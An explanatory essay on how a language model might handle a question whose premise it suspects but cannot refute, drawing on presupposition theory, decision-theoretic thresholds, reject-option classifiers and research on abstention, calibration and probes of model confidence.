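# How a language model should handle a premise it suspects is false but cannot refute

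## What it means to doubt a premise without being able to refute it

Nearly every question put to a language model contains a *premise*, something the user's message states or implies is true. Most premises are true and need no comment, and some are false but the model knows enough to correct them. A *suspected premise* is one the model thinks may well be false, though it has no evidence that would settle the matter. The model may leave the user misled if it goes along with the premise, or wrongly contradict a user who was right if it objects.

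Two invented questions show the difficulty. In the *bridge question*, a user names a small town and asks why its bridge stayed closed for two years after a flood in 1911. The model doubts the bridge stayed closed that long, because a town that depends on one crossing usually puts up some kind of replacement sooner, but it recalls no record that would confirm or refute the closure. In the *tablets question*, a user names two medicines and asks how far apart to take them, "since they don't interact". The model faintly recalls a warning about the pair but may be confusing one of them with a similar drug.

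A model can "doubt" a premise without having beliefs as a person does. Its training only has to make it treat the premise as less likely to be true than most things users say. How strong the doubt must be before the model should mention it depends on how much harm would come from questioning a true premise and from accepting a false one. A bad answer about tablets can do far more harm than one about a bridge.

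### How a question carries a premise

The two-year closure is a *presupposition* of the bridge question because the wording takes it for granted, and any direct answer accepts it. The standard test for a presupposition is to negate a sentence and see what it still implies. "It was lack of money that kept the bridge closed for two years" and "It wasn't lack of money that kept the bridge closed for two years" both imply that the bridge was closed for two years. Turning the sentence into a question or adding "perhaps" also preserves this implication. Linguists call this projection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) treats it as the hallmark of presupposition.

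The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a neater definition for questions from Belnap and Steel's 1976 work, on which a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. The answer "Because the county ran out of money" can be true only if the bridge was closed. The reply "It reopened within a month" denies the presupposition, and most theorists class such a reply as a corrective answer rather than a direct one.

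In the tablets question, by contrast, the user states the premise outright, as a reason. "Four hours" could be a correct answer even if the medicines did interact, because spacing doses is one way of dealing with an interaction. But the question also presupposes that some interval is suitable, which is false if nobody should combine the two medicines at any interval. A reply that names an interval accepts this presupposition and leaves the stated premise unchallenged.

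Philosophers disagree about what a false presupposition does to a sentence. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it claims, in part, that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence takes the king's existence for granted and, since there is no king, is neither true nor false. By 1964 Strawson had softened his position. If someone says that Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool, and there is no pool, it seems natural enough to call the statement false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson's later view was that the effect of a false presupposition depends on what the sentence is about. The swimming pool sentence is about Jones, so it still has a topic even though there is no pool.

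A model has much less reason to interrupt when it doubts a detail that could be wrong without spoiling the answer than when it doubts the thing the user wants explained. If the flood came in 1912, the user has the year wrong, but an answer about county finances is still useful. If the bridge never closed, no explanation of the closure can be right. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* collects cases in which a claim still holds although something it presupposes is false. One is Strawson's remark that the "United States Chamber of Deputies" contains representatives of two major parties, where only the name is wrong.

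In the 1970s, Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from sentences to speakers. In his view, speakers presuppose what they expect to be in the common ground, which *What is Presupposition Accommodation?* (von Fintel, 2000) describes as the propositions that participants mutually take for granted and no longer treat as open to discussion. But people often presuppose things their listeners have never heard. For example, someone who can't come to a meeting because "I have to pick up my cat at the veterinarian" presupposes that they have a cat, and listeners who didn't know this continue the conversation without objecting.

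Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this adjustment *accommodation*. When a speaker says something that requires a missing presupposition, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has played incorrectly, and the count does not become four to make the walk correct. The score of a conversation does tend to change so that what people say counts as acceptable. Accommodation changes only what the parties take for granted, not the history of the bridge.

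*Silent acceptance*, which means answering as if the premise were true with no sign of doubt, is therefore common in human conversation too, though listeners don't accept every premise this way. Von Fintel describes two situations in which they do. They may have no opinion on the point, assume that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker. Or they may let the point pass because it is irrelevant to their concerns and they want the conversation to run smoothly. The later draft, *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006), adds that listeners go along only if doing so doesn't mean accepting a controversial claim that the speaker should have put up for discussion. Listeners also accept plausible premises more readily. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a listener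 unsure whether the speaker has a pet, who will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin.

The bridge question does not meet these conditions well. The model already has an opinion on the subject of the question, since it leans towards thinking the closure didn't happen. Whether it should trust the user is harder to judge. The user may have a grandmother's diary that records the closure, and their saying that the bridge stayed closed is some evidence that it did. Trust is also hard to judge in the tablet question, because the user may have asked a pharmacist or may have guessed.

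Objecting to a presupposition takes more than an ordinary "no". Yablo illustrates a test, adapted from von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004), that uses the reply "Hey, wait a minute". If a friend says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", you can reply "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru", because the friend presupposed the guru. "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport" would be silly, since the point of the remark was to tell you that. In a Stanford teaching handout, Potts observes that replying "No, he didn't" or even "I doubt it" to "Sam quit smoking" doesn't dispute that Sam used to smoke. To dispute that, a speaker has to interrupt the conversation and raise the presupposition explicitly, as in "Just a second: Sam never smoked!"

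If a model answers the bridge question with "I'm not certain why," the reply sounds candid, but it expresses doubt about the cause and leaves the closure unquestioned. The model has to mention the premise itself to *flag* it (tell the user that it is doubtful without declaring it false) or to *contest* it (tell the user that it is false).

### Suspicion, ignorance and questions nobody can answer

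Suspecting that a premise is false is one of four situations that call for different replies. The easiest is when the model knows the premise is false. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a collection of about 8,400 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, includes one that asks how exactly current is stored in power plants. The most popular reply was that it isn't stored, and that the grid balances supply against demand as it goes. A model that knows how a grid works should contest the premise, because correcting it answers the question.

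In the bridge example, the model has a specific reason to doubt the premise but nothing that settles whether it is false. If the user instead asks why the town painted its bridge green, the model may again recall no record, but plenty of bridges are green, so it has no specific reason for doubt and no view on the premise. Having no view doesn't mean the premise has a one-half chance of being false. Most of what people take for granted is true, so a sensible starting estimate is the share of questions of that kind that rest on a false premise. Suspicion begins when something about the particular premise raises the estimate well above that share.

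Other questions have no answer even when their premises are true. If nobody counted how many people crossed the bridge on the day before the flood, the model should say that no one knows, without warning about the premise. Research on question answering has tended to label both these questions and those with false presuppositions "unanswerable". Yu and colleagues object because one can answer a question with a false presupposition by correcting it. They also separate false presuppositions from those that a given passage merely fails to verify. The two are easy to confuse in practice. A model should not tell the user that a closure never happened just because a document does not mention it.

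Finding the premise can be as hard as judging it. *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025) gives the example "Why can bald people grow beards?" Bald people can grow beards, so checking the stated fact reveals no error. The mistake is the unstated assumption that head hair and facial hair are the same. Sometimes it is unclear whether the user assumes anything false. Yu and colleagues classify as ambiguous a question about how executives hold board positions at several Fortune 500 companies. The person asking may think a board seat is a full-time job, or may just be curious.

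Such cases are fairly common. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of their false presuppositions by type, only 6% concerned the existence of something, as in the well-known King of France example. Another 44% concerned a property of something or a link between facts, and they describe both types as often very implicit. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model looking only for grammatical signals would miss many of users' false premises.

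### Why refutation may be out of reach

The bridge question is hard because few documents discuss a small town's bridge, and the model may have been trained on none of them. The absence of any memory of a closure is therefore weak evidence that none happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-year closure of a famous bridge would leave a trace in the model's memory 95 times in 100. Finding no trace would then cut the odds that the closure happened by a factor of twenty. If a closure in the small town would leave a trace only 2 times in 100, finding none would barely change the odds. The model's doubt about the bridge has to rest on how towns usually behave, which can justify suspicion but can't refute the premise.

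A model can also know little about something that is well documented elsewhere. In the tablets question, it has only a faint recollection that it cannot trace to a source. Reference works record whether two medicines interact, so checking the right one might resolve the doubt.

A model may also be unable to refute a premise because it concerns something that happened after the training data end. Suppose a user asks why a minister resigned last week, and the model's data show the minister securely in office. The data may be accurate for their date, but they can't establish what happened last week. How surprising the resignation seems is also a poor guide to whether it happened, because people tend to ask about surprising news, and models have denied real events because they seemed surprising.

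Finally, some facts are private. If a user asks why their cat hides whenever their brother visits, only the user knows whether it does. Von Fintel's first condition fits these cases best, because the listener has no independent knowledge and the speaker is well placed to know. Accepting the premise is normally right. But one sentence often contains both private and public facts. If the user writes that a pharmacist said the tablets don't interact, the model has good reason to take the user's word about what the pharmacist said. Whether the tablets interact is still a public question, and the user or the pharmacist may have misunderstood.

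### Counting the errors

Silently accepting a false premise is a *miss*, and flagging or contesting a true one is a *false alarm*. The number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all questions that rest on a false premise, and partly on how well the model's doubts distinguish false premises from true ones.

Suppose the model gives each premise a score, its estimated probability that the premise is false. These scores can be good in two ways, and they can be good in one way but not the other. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 30% of the premises that score 30% will turn out false. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank false premises above true ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen false premise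 scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose we score the premises of 100 invented questions in three different ways, and 25 of the questions have a false premise. The model flags every premise that scores 50% or more and silently accepts the rest.

| Scores given | Calibrated? | AUROC | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
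| Flat: 25% to all 100 premises | Yes | 0.50 | 25 | 0 |
| Sorted: 85% to 20 premises (17 false), 10% to the other 80 (8 false) | Yes | 0.82 | 8 | 3 |
| Inflated: the same two groups, scored 99% and 60% | No | 0.82 | 0 | 75 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which premise to flag, because it gives every premise the base rate. The sorted score is also calibrated, but it tends to rank false premises above true ones. There are 25 × 75 = 1,875 ways to pair a false premise with a true one. The sorted score ranks 1,224 pairs correctly and ties on 627, which gives (1,224 + 313.5) / 1,875 = 0.82 when each tie counts as half. The inflated score ranks the premises just as well, but its values are so high that the model flags all of them. Someone who knew this could correct it by moving the threshold or rescaling the scores. Rescaling would not help the flat score, because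 every premise would still have the same score.

Even with a good score, most of a model's warnings can be wrong if false premises are rare. The sorted score catches 17 of 25 false premises (68%) and flags 3 of 75 true ones (4%). At those rates, if only 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, the model flags 34 false premises and 38 true ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. The AUROC is unchanged, but the score is no longer calibrated, because premises that score 85% now turn out false only 47% of the time.

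Published base rates vary at least that much. Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 25% of their questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, counting those that the most upvoted comment corrected. They report that another team found 10% on the same forum because it left out partial corrections. They put the share below 5% for a widely used, heavily filtered set of questions. Two other test collections that Wang and Blanco use contain false assumptions in half their questions, but that even split suits an experiment and should not be read as a natural rate. None of these figures comes from everyday traffic to a chat assistant. People go to Explain Like I'm Five because something puzzles them, and false premises often cause puzzlement, so 25% is probably too high for users who want a recipe or a letter rewritten.

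## When a doubt is worth stating: weighing the two errors

To decide whether a particular doubt is worth stating, a model has to weigh both how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. Counting misses and false alarms isn't enough, because a count treats all misses as equally bad, and all false alarms too.

If the model doesn't question a false premise, the harm is whatever follows from the user relying on it. False alarms do harm that is harder to see. A user may spend an hour rechecking something that was right, and after several needless warnings will give the next one less attention.

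### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the premise is false, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Silent acceptance costs M if the premise is false and nothing if it is true, so its expected loss is pM. Flagging costs F if the premise is true. Assume for now that it costs nothing if the premise is false, because the warning works. Its expected loss is then (1 − p)F, and the model should flag when

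pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two errors, so nobody has to estimate either harm separately.

For the bridge question, suppose that casting doubt on a real closure is about as bad as letting an imaginary one stand. Then M = F and the threshold is 0.5. The model should mention its doubt if it thinks the closure probably didn't happen, and otherwise just answer. For the tablets question, suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 1/100, so a 2% suspicion justifies a warning. Both ratios are invented, and 99 was chosen only to give a round threshold.

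A model can therefore be 95% confident that the tablets don't interact and still be right to raise the possibility that they do, just as people ask a guest about nut allergies before serving a cake even when they don't expect the answer to be yes.

Some users skim past a warning or read it and carry on, so the assumption that it always works is too generous. If a flag averts only a fraction e of the harm, the expected loss from flagging becomes (1 − p)F + p(1 − e)M, and the threshold rises to F / (F + eM). With e = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 for the bridge and about 0.02 for the tablets. With e = 0.1, it is 0.91 and 0.09. Fewer doubts are worth stating because correct warnings prevent less harm, while false alarms do as much harm as before.

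With the tablets, though, improving the warning makes more sense than leaving it out. Putting the doubt before the dosing interval, instead of in the last line, should raise e. It may also raise F, since a prominent warning is more of a nuisance when it is wrong. If the change doubles both, the threshold stays the same.

### Seven possible actions

Besides staying silent or flagging its doubt, a model can give a *conditional answer*, on the stated assumption that the premise is true, or contest the premise outright. It can also ask the user, look the matter up or decline to answer. Each action has one loss if the premise is true and another if it is false, and the expected loss weights them by 1 − p and p. The table gives invented losses in units of F, with p set at 0.4 for the bridge and 0.05 for the tablets.

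| Action | Loss if premise true | Loss if premise false | Expected loss, bridge (M = 1) | Expected loss, tablets (M = 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept silently | 0 | M | 0.40 | 4.95 |
| Answer conditionally | 0.3 | 0.5M | 0.38 | 2.76 |
| Flag | 1 | 0.2M | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| Contest | 3 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.85 |
| Ask the user | 0.5 | 0.4M | 0.46 | 2.46 |
| Look it up | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decline to answer | 2 | 0.5M | 1.40 | 4.38 |

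Looking it up has the lowest loss for both questions, but the figures in that row hold only if the source settles the matter. That is a reasonable assumption for the tablets. A search for the bridge may find nothing, and then the model has incurred a loss of 0.3 and still has to choose. If the model can't look things up, flagging the doubt has the lowest loss for the tablets. For the bridge, a conditional answer does, though silently accepting the premise is almost as good.

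Declining to answer is worse than flagging the doubt, whether or not the premise is true. For example, a user who is refused a dosing interval doesn't learn that the medicines might interact, and may take both anyway.

The extra actions also replace the single threshold with several. If we leave out asking and looking things up, the model should silently accept the premise about the bridge until p reaches 37.5%, answer conditionally from there to 70%, flag its doubt from 70% to 91%, and contest the premise above that. The order is the same for the tablets, but the thresholds are about 0.6%, 2.3% and 9.2%. If the harms were weighted differently, these thresholds would move, and an action could drop out of the sequence.

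### What a check is worth

Suppose a check always reveals whether the premise is true but adds a loss of k. Without the check, the model's expected loss is pM if it silently accepts the premise and (1 − p)F if it flags it. The check is worth running when k is less than both.

As p increases, pM rises and (1 − p)F falls, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they cross, at the threshold. For the bridge, a check is worth up to 0.5F when p is 0.5, but only 0.05F when p is 0.05 or 0.95. A model that is nearly sure gains little from checking, because the result will seldom change what it does.

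For the tablets, the value of a check peaks at 0.99F, at p = 0.01. Even when a premise is dangerous, a check is never worth more than avoiding one false alarm, because the model could always just warn the user, and the expected loss from warning is at most F as long as warnings work. If a warning leaves a fifth of the harm in place, as in the table, a check at p = 0.05 is worth 1.94F instead of 0.95F. The value of a check then keeps rising beyond the threshold, because the expected harm that a warning fails to prevent grows with p.

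Real checks are sometimes wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember users' preferences, considers a case where both errors are equally harmful and the agent can ask a question at a fixed penalty. If the agent acts on the reply, asking is worthwhile when the penalty plus the chance of a wrong reply is less than the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 and one reply in five is wrong, asking is worthwhile at p = 0.4 but not at p = 0.25. This is a mathematical result, not evidence of how accurate users' replies are.

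When one error is much worse than the other, asking can be pointless even if the reply is informative, because no reply would change what the model should do. Suppose the model asks whether a pharmacist has approved the two medicines together, and that replies to such questions are right 80% of the time. A reassuring reply lowers p from 0.05 to about 0.013, which is still above the threshold of 0.01, so the model should warn the user whatever they reply. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. The benchmark hides facts from an agent and uses a solver to compute how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

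Decision theorists call the expected gain from a check the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models decide when to question a user by weighing this gain against the burden of answering. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest advantage where questions were burdensome. The users in these tests had left something out of their requests, which is easier to resolve than a mistake, because someone who omitted a travel date can usually supply it.

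### Where the rule comes from

Engineers faced a similar choice when they built machines to read printed characters. A machine that can't tell a smudged 3 from an 8 can guess, or reject the character and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow gave the best rule for rejection in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine should reject whenever its probability for the most likely label is at most 1 − c.

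*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two labels. Applied to premises with a rejection penalty of c = 0.2, the rule would have the model accept a premise when the probability that it is false is below 20%, contest it above 80%, and flag it in between. The rule fits premises only loosely, because its penalty for a rejection (here, a flag) is the same whether or not the premise is true, while a flag does most of its damage when the premise is true. It also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they clearly aren't in the tablets example. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. For instance, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection penalty vary from case to case.

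Signal detection theory, which John Swets and other psychologists applied to perception and later to medical diagnosis, distinguishes between the ability to detect a signal and the readiness to report one. A sentry reports fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime because they have lowered their threshold for raising the alarm, even though their hearing is no better. They miss fewer intruders but raise more false alarms. Similarly, a model that flags premises more readily will miss fewer false ones but question more true ones. To reduce both errors together, it has to get better at telling false premises from true ones.

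### How scoring shapes what models do

Developers usually give a language model a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for such admissions.

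Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q exceeds t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0. The penalty corresponds to the ratio M/F in the rule for premises. If it is 99 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident, just as it should leave the tablets premise alone only when it is at least 99% confident that the premise is true.

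Telling models about the penalty for wrong answers has had limited effect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models from late 2025. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of questions wrong.

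Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models could tell when they were likely to be wrong by asking for their confidence and then applying the threshold to it mechanically. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. So the stated confidence contained useful information that the model hadn't acted on, but it was still too high, since the score stayed below zero.

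An instruction's wording can affect abstention far more than the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models had mostly responded to being offered the words "I abstain", which a developer who saw only the first result might mistake for greater care.

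Training changes behaviour more. Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into the training reward. Raising it from 0 to 10 points cut wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. But they had to train a separate model for each penalty, and a single model that read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace that kind of failure partly to how a common training method scales rewards. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the sample contains correct and wrong answers but no abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so an error with a 9-point penalty produces the same training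 signal as one with a 1-point penalty. They removed the division and limited the largest penalties. In the one small model tested, the abstention rate then rose from about 19% to 49% as the confidence target went from 0.1 to 0.9. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% that the highest target requires.

These results carry over to premises only in part. In principle, doubt about the premise should already lower confidence in the answer. An explanation of the closure can be right only if the bridge closed, so its chance of being right is at most 1 − p. If p = 0.4 and the model has an even chance of picking the right cause if the closure happened, q is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A model with a target of 0.5 would then hold back without considering the premise separately. But in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested models on questions that Yu and colleagues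 collected from Explain Like I'm Five and found that their confidence in an answer reflects almost nothing about whether the premise is sound.

A second gap is that the penalty scheme favours "I don't know" over a wrong answer, though that reply leaves a suspected premise unquestioned. On a benchmark where every question has a reference answer, flagging a premise can never score higher than abstaining, so a model gains nothing by learning to flag. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete, and mention hedging and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. To teach the rule for premises, a test would need to mix true and false premises and apply a penalty of M for each miss and F for each false alarm.

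### When the costs or the probability are uncertain

A developer can't know how much a miss would harm each user. Kalai and colleagues say their penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. They accept targets that may be arbitrary, as long as the question states them.

However, rough estimates of how bad each error is are often enough. At p = 0.3, the model should flag the doubt if a miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm, so ratios of 10 and 1,000 lead to the same decision. Where users differ and the model can't tell them apart, it can use the average M, because expected loss rises in proportion to M. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about the bridge are just curious, with M = F, and the tenth is writing the text of a memorial plaque, with M = 21F.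 The average is 3F, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. If the user mentions the plaque, the model should use that user's M instead, and the threshold drops to about 0.05.

Another approach is to limit how often errors occur instead of estimating how bad each one is. In statistics, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson did this in 1933 by fixing the rate of one error and then making the other as rare as possible. Wagner set two limits for language models. They could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions, and at most half of the questions they would get wrong. On one model with 8 billion parameters, separate thresholds for the question and the answer met both limits while letting through 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence. That comparison rests on only 16 correct answers. Setting limits still requires judging how bad each error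 is, since somebody has to decide that 15% is tolerable, and it would not be for questions about medicines.

The probability p may be wrong too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The rule can tolerate some error, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. If the model's estimate falls on the wrong side, the extra expected loss is (F + M) times the distance between the true p and the threshold. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for wrong decisions to answer. Suppose the true p for the bridge is 0.45 and the model estimates 0.55. It flags the premise when it should have stayed silent, which adds 0.1F to the expected loss.

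A wrong estimate of p can do more harm in the tablets example. If the true p is 0.05 and the model puts it at 0.005, staying silent adds 4F of expected harm. Overestimating p can never add more than F, the harm from one needless warning. Few people would trust a model to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so when a miss would be so much worse than a needless warning, the model should treat any specific doubt as over the threshold.

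A developer can also correct the scores before applying a threshold. Moon did this using questions with known answers, and at a target of 0.5 it worked better than leaving the decision to the models. The correction was less reliable when the questions changed. At a target of 0.75, a correction learned from one set of quiz questions and applied to another did worse than never answering. A threshold tuned on history questions may be wrong for questions about medicines, so a developer would need test cases from both.

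### Honesty as a limit on the calculation

Some people will object to weighing the two errors at all. They will argue that if honesty is a duty, a model shouldn't keep quiet about a doubt just because mentioning it would be a nuisance.

The objection is right about some cases. Suppose a user is in a hurry and hates caveats, so a false alarm about the bridge is nine times as bad as a miss. The threshold becomes 0.9, and the model should then explain the closure even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that the closure never happened. This would lead the user to believe something the model thinks is probably false. The tablets example can produce the opposite fault. With the losses in the table and p at 0.1, contesting has an expected loss of 2.70 and flagging has 2.88. The option with the lower expected loss is to tell the user that the medicines interact, although the model thinks there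 is a 90% chance that they don't.

For the sake of honesty, a model shouldn't contest a premise it thinks is probably true or silently accept one it thinks is probably false, even if doing so would probably cause less harm.

A model doesn't have to voice every doubt. Almost every premise has some chance of being false, and a person who answers a question about a bridge without mentioning a 3% chance that the user has the wrong town isn't lying. If a model attached a caveat to every premise, users couldn't tell serious doubts from trivial ones and would have a worse idea of the model's assessment.

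The hardest cases are doubts of perhaps 20% to 50% about something harmless. The user would probably want to know about the doubt, although staying silent wouldn't be a lie. A conditional answer suits these cases well because it doesn't commit the model to the premise and adds only a few words. For the bridge question at p = 0.4, the expected losses are almost equal, and honesty is a good reason to prefer the conditional answer.

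## What a model can tell about its own doubt

The rule for stating a doubt requires p, the probability that the premise is false, but a language model doesn't produce this number when it answers. Researchers have tried to extract it from the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, its later assessment of that answer, its prediction of whether it can answer at all, its reply to a direct question about the premise, and measurements of its internal state.

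### How to compute each signal

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the *token probability* of the whole answer. Each extra token can only lower the product, which counts against long answers, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They may also record how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens. Both measures take almost no extra computation because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

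The probabilities a model assigns to text are weak evidence about a premise because they measure how likely the text is *given the question*. "Because the county ran out of money" is a likely answer to a question about a long bridge closure, whether or not the bridge ever closed. Some methods sample several answers and group them by meaning, so that different wordings of one explanation count together, but they still take the question as given.

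Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two signals obtained by asking the model about itself. For one of them, *P(True)*, they showed the model an answer it had written and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score was the probability it put on "(A)". For their largest model (52 billion parameters), answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the scores improved when the model could compare the answer with its other attempts at the same question. Calibration depended on first showing the model some solved examples. Without them, scores for typical answers were close to 0.5.

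*P(IK)*, short for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on story completion, and its calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor. Training on several kinds of task raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

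P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two similar models trained on different text, and found that each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Both signals measure doubt about a premise only indirectly. A well-calibrated P(True) of 0.9 for an explanation of the closure would put p at 0.1 or less, since the explanation can't be right unless the bridge closed. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model would also give one when it doesn't doubt the premise but doesn't know the reason, such as when it is asked why the town painted its bridge green.

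In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which is the closest a model can come to rejecting the question in a multiple-choice test. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

The *direct question* is the simplest signal. Wagner asked models "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The question addresses the premise itself, but the model has to find the premise before it can judge it, and the score also depends on how readily the model says yes to such questions.

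A *linear probe* estimates whether a question has a false premise from the model's internal state instead of its words. The model represents each question as long lists of numbers, called activations or the hidden state. A researcher collects these lists for several hundred questions whose premises are already labelled true or false, then fits a weighted sum that comes out higher for the false ones. A simpler version averages the lists for each group and measures where a new question falls along the line between the two averages. Both versions require labelled examples and access to the model's internals. A model can't use the probe's score while talking to a user unless its developer has built that score into the system.

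### Testing the signals on real questions

Wagner compared all of these signals on five open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner measured P(IK) by asking the model a yes-or-no question ("Can you correctly answer the following question?"), with no trained output. The first test used SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no determinate answer. Most models received 150 of each. Wagner sorted the results into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and unanswerable questions, then fitted equally simple classifiers to answer confidence and to the hidden state.

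Answer confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. On average, the models were about as confident when a question had no answer as when they got an answerable one wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter model was slightly more confident when there was no answer. Low confidence therefore can't show whether the model's answer is wrong or the question has no answer.

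A probe trained on the hidden state separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.99. To check whether this was an artefact of training the probe to group right and wrong answers together, Wagner trained a probe without any wrongly answered questions. It still classified those questions as answerable.

But the near-perfect figure is a misleading guide to detecting false premises. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. A classifier that used no language model and saw only which words each question contained reached 0.87. So most of the information the probe needed was in the questions' wording. The bridge question's wording is the same whether or not the bridge closed, so it gives a probe no such information.

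Wagner's second test avoids most of this problem by using questions that Yu and colleagues collected from Explain Like I'm Five. Wagner drew 500 with sound premises and 500 with false ones. Both kinds come from the same forum and similar dates, and the word-only classifier fell to 0.59. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware: is the question answerable? | Reddit: is the premise false? |
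|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), as a yes-or-no question | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Direct question about the premise | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference of averages | – | 0.74–0.78 |

On the Reddit questions, answer confidence performs close to chance. The direct question does better, scoring 0.64 to 0.67 on four models, but it fails on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which classified nearly every question as sound.

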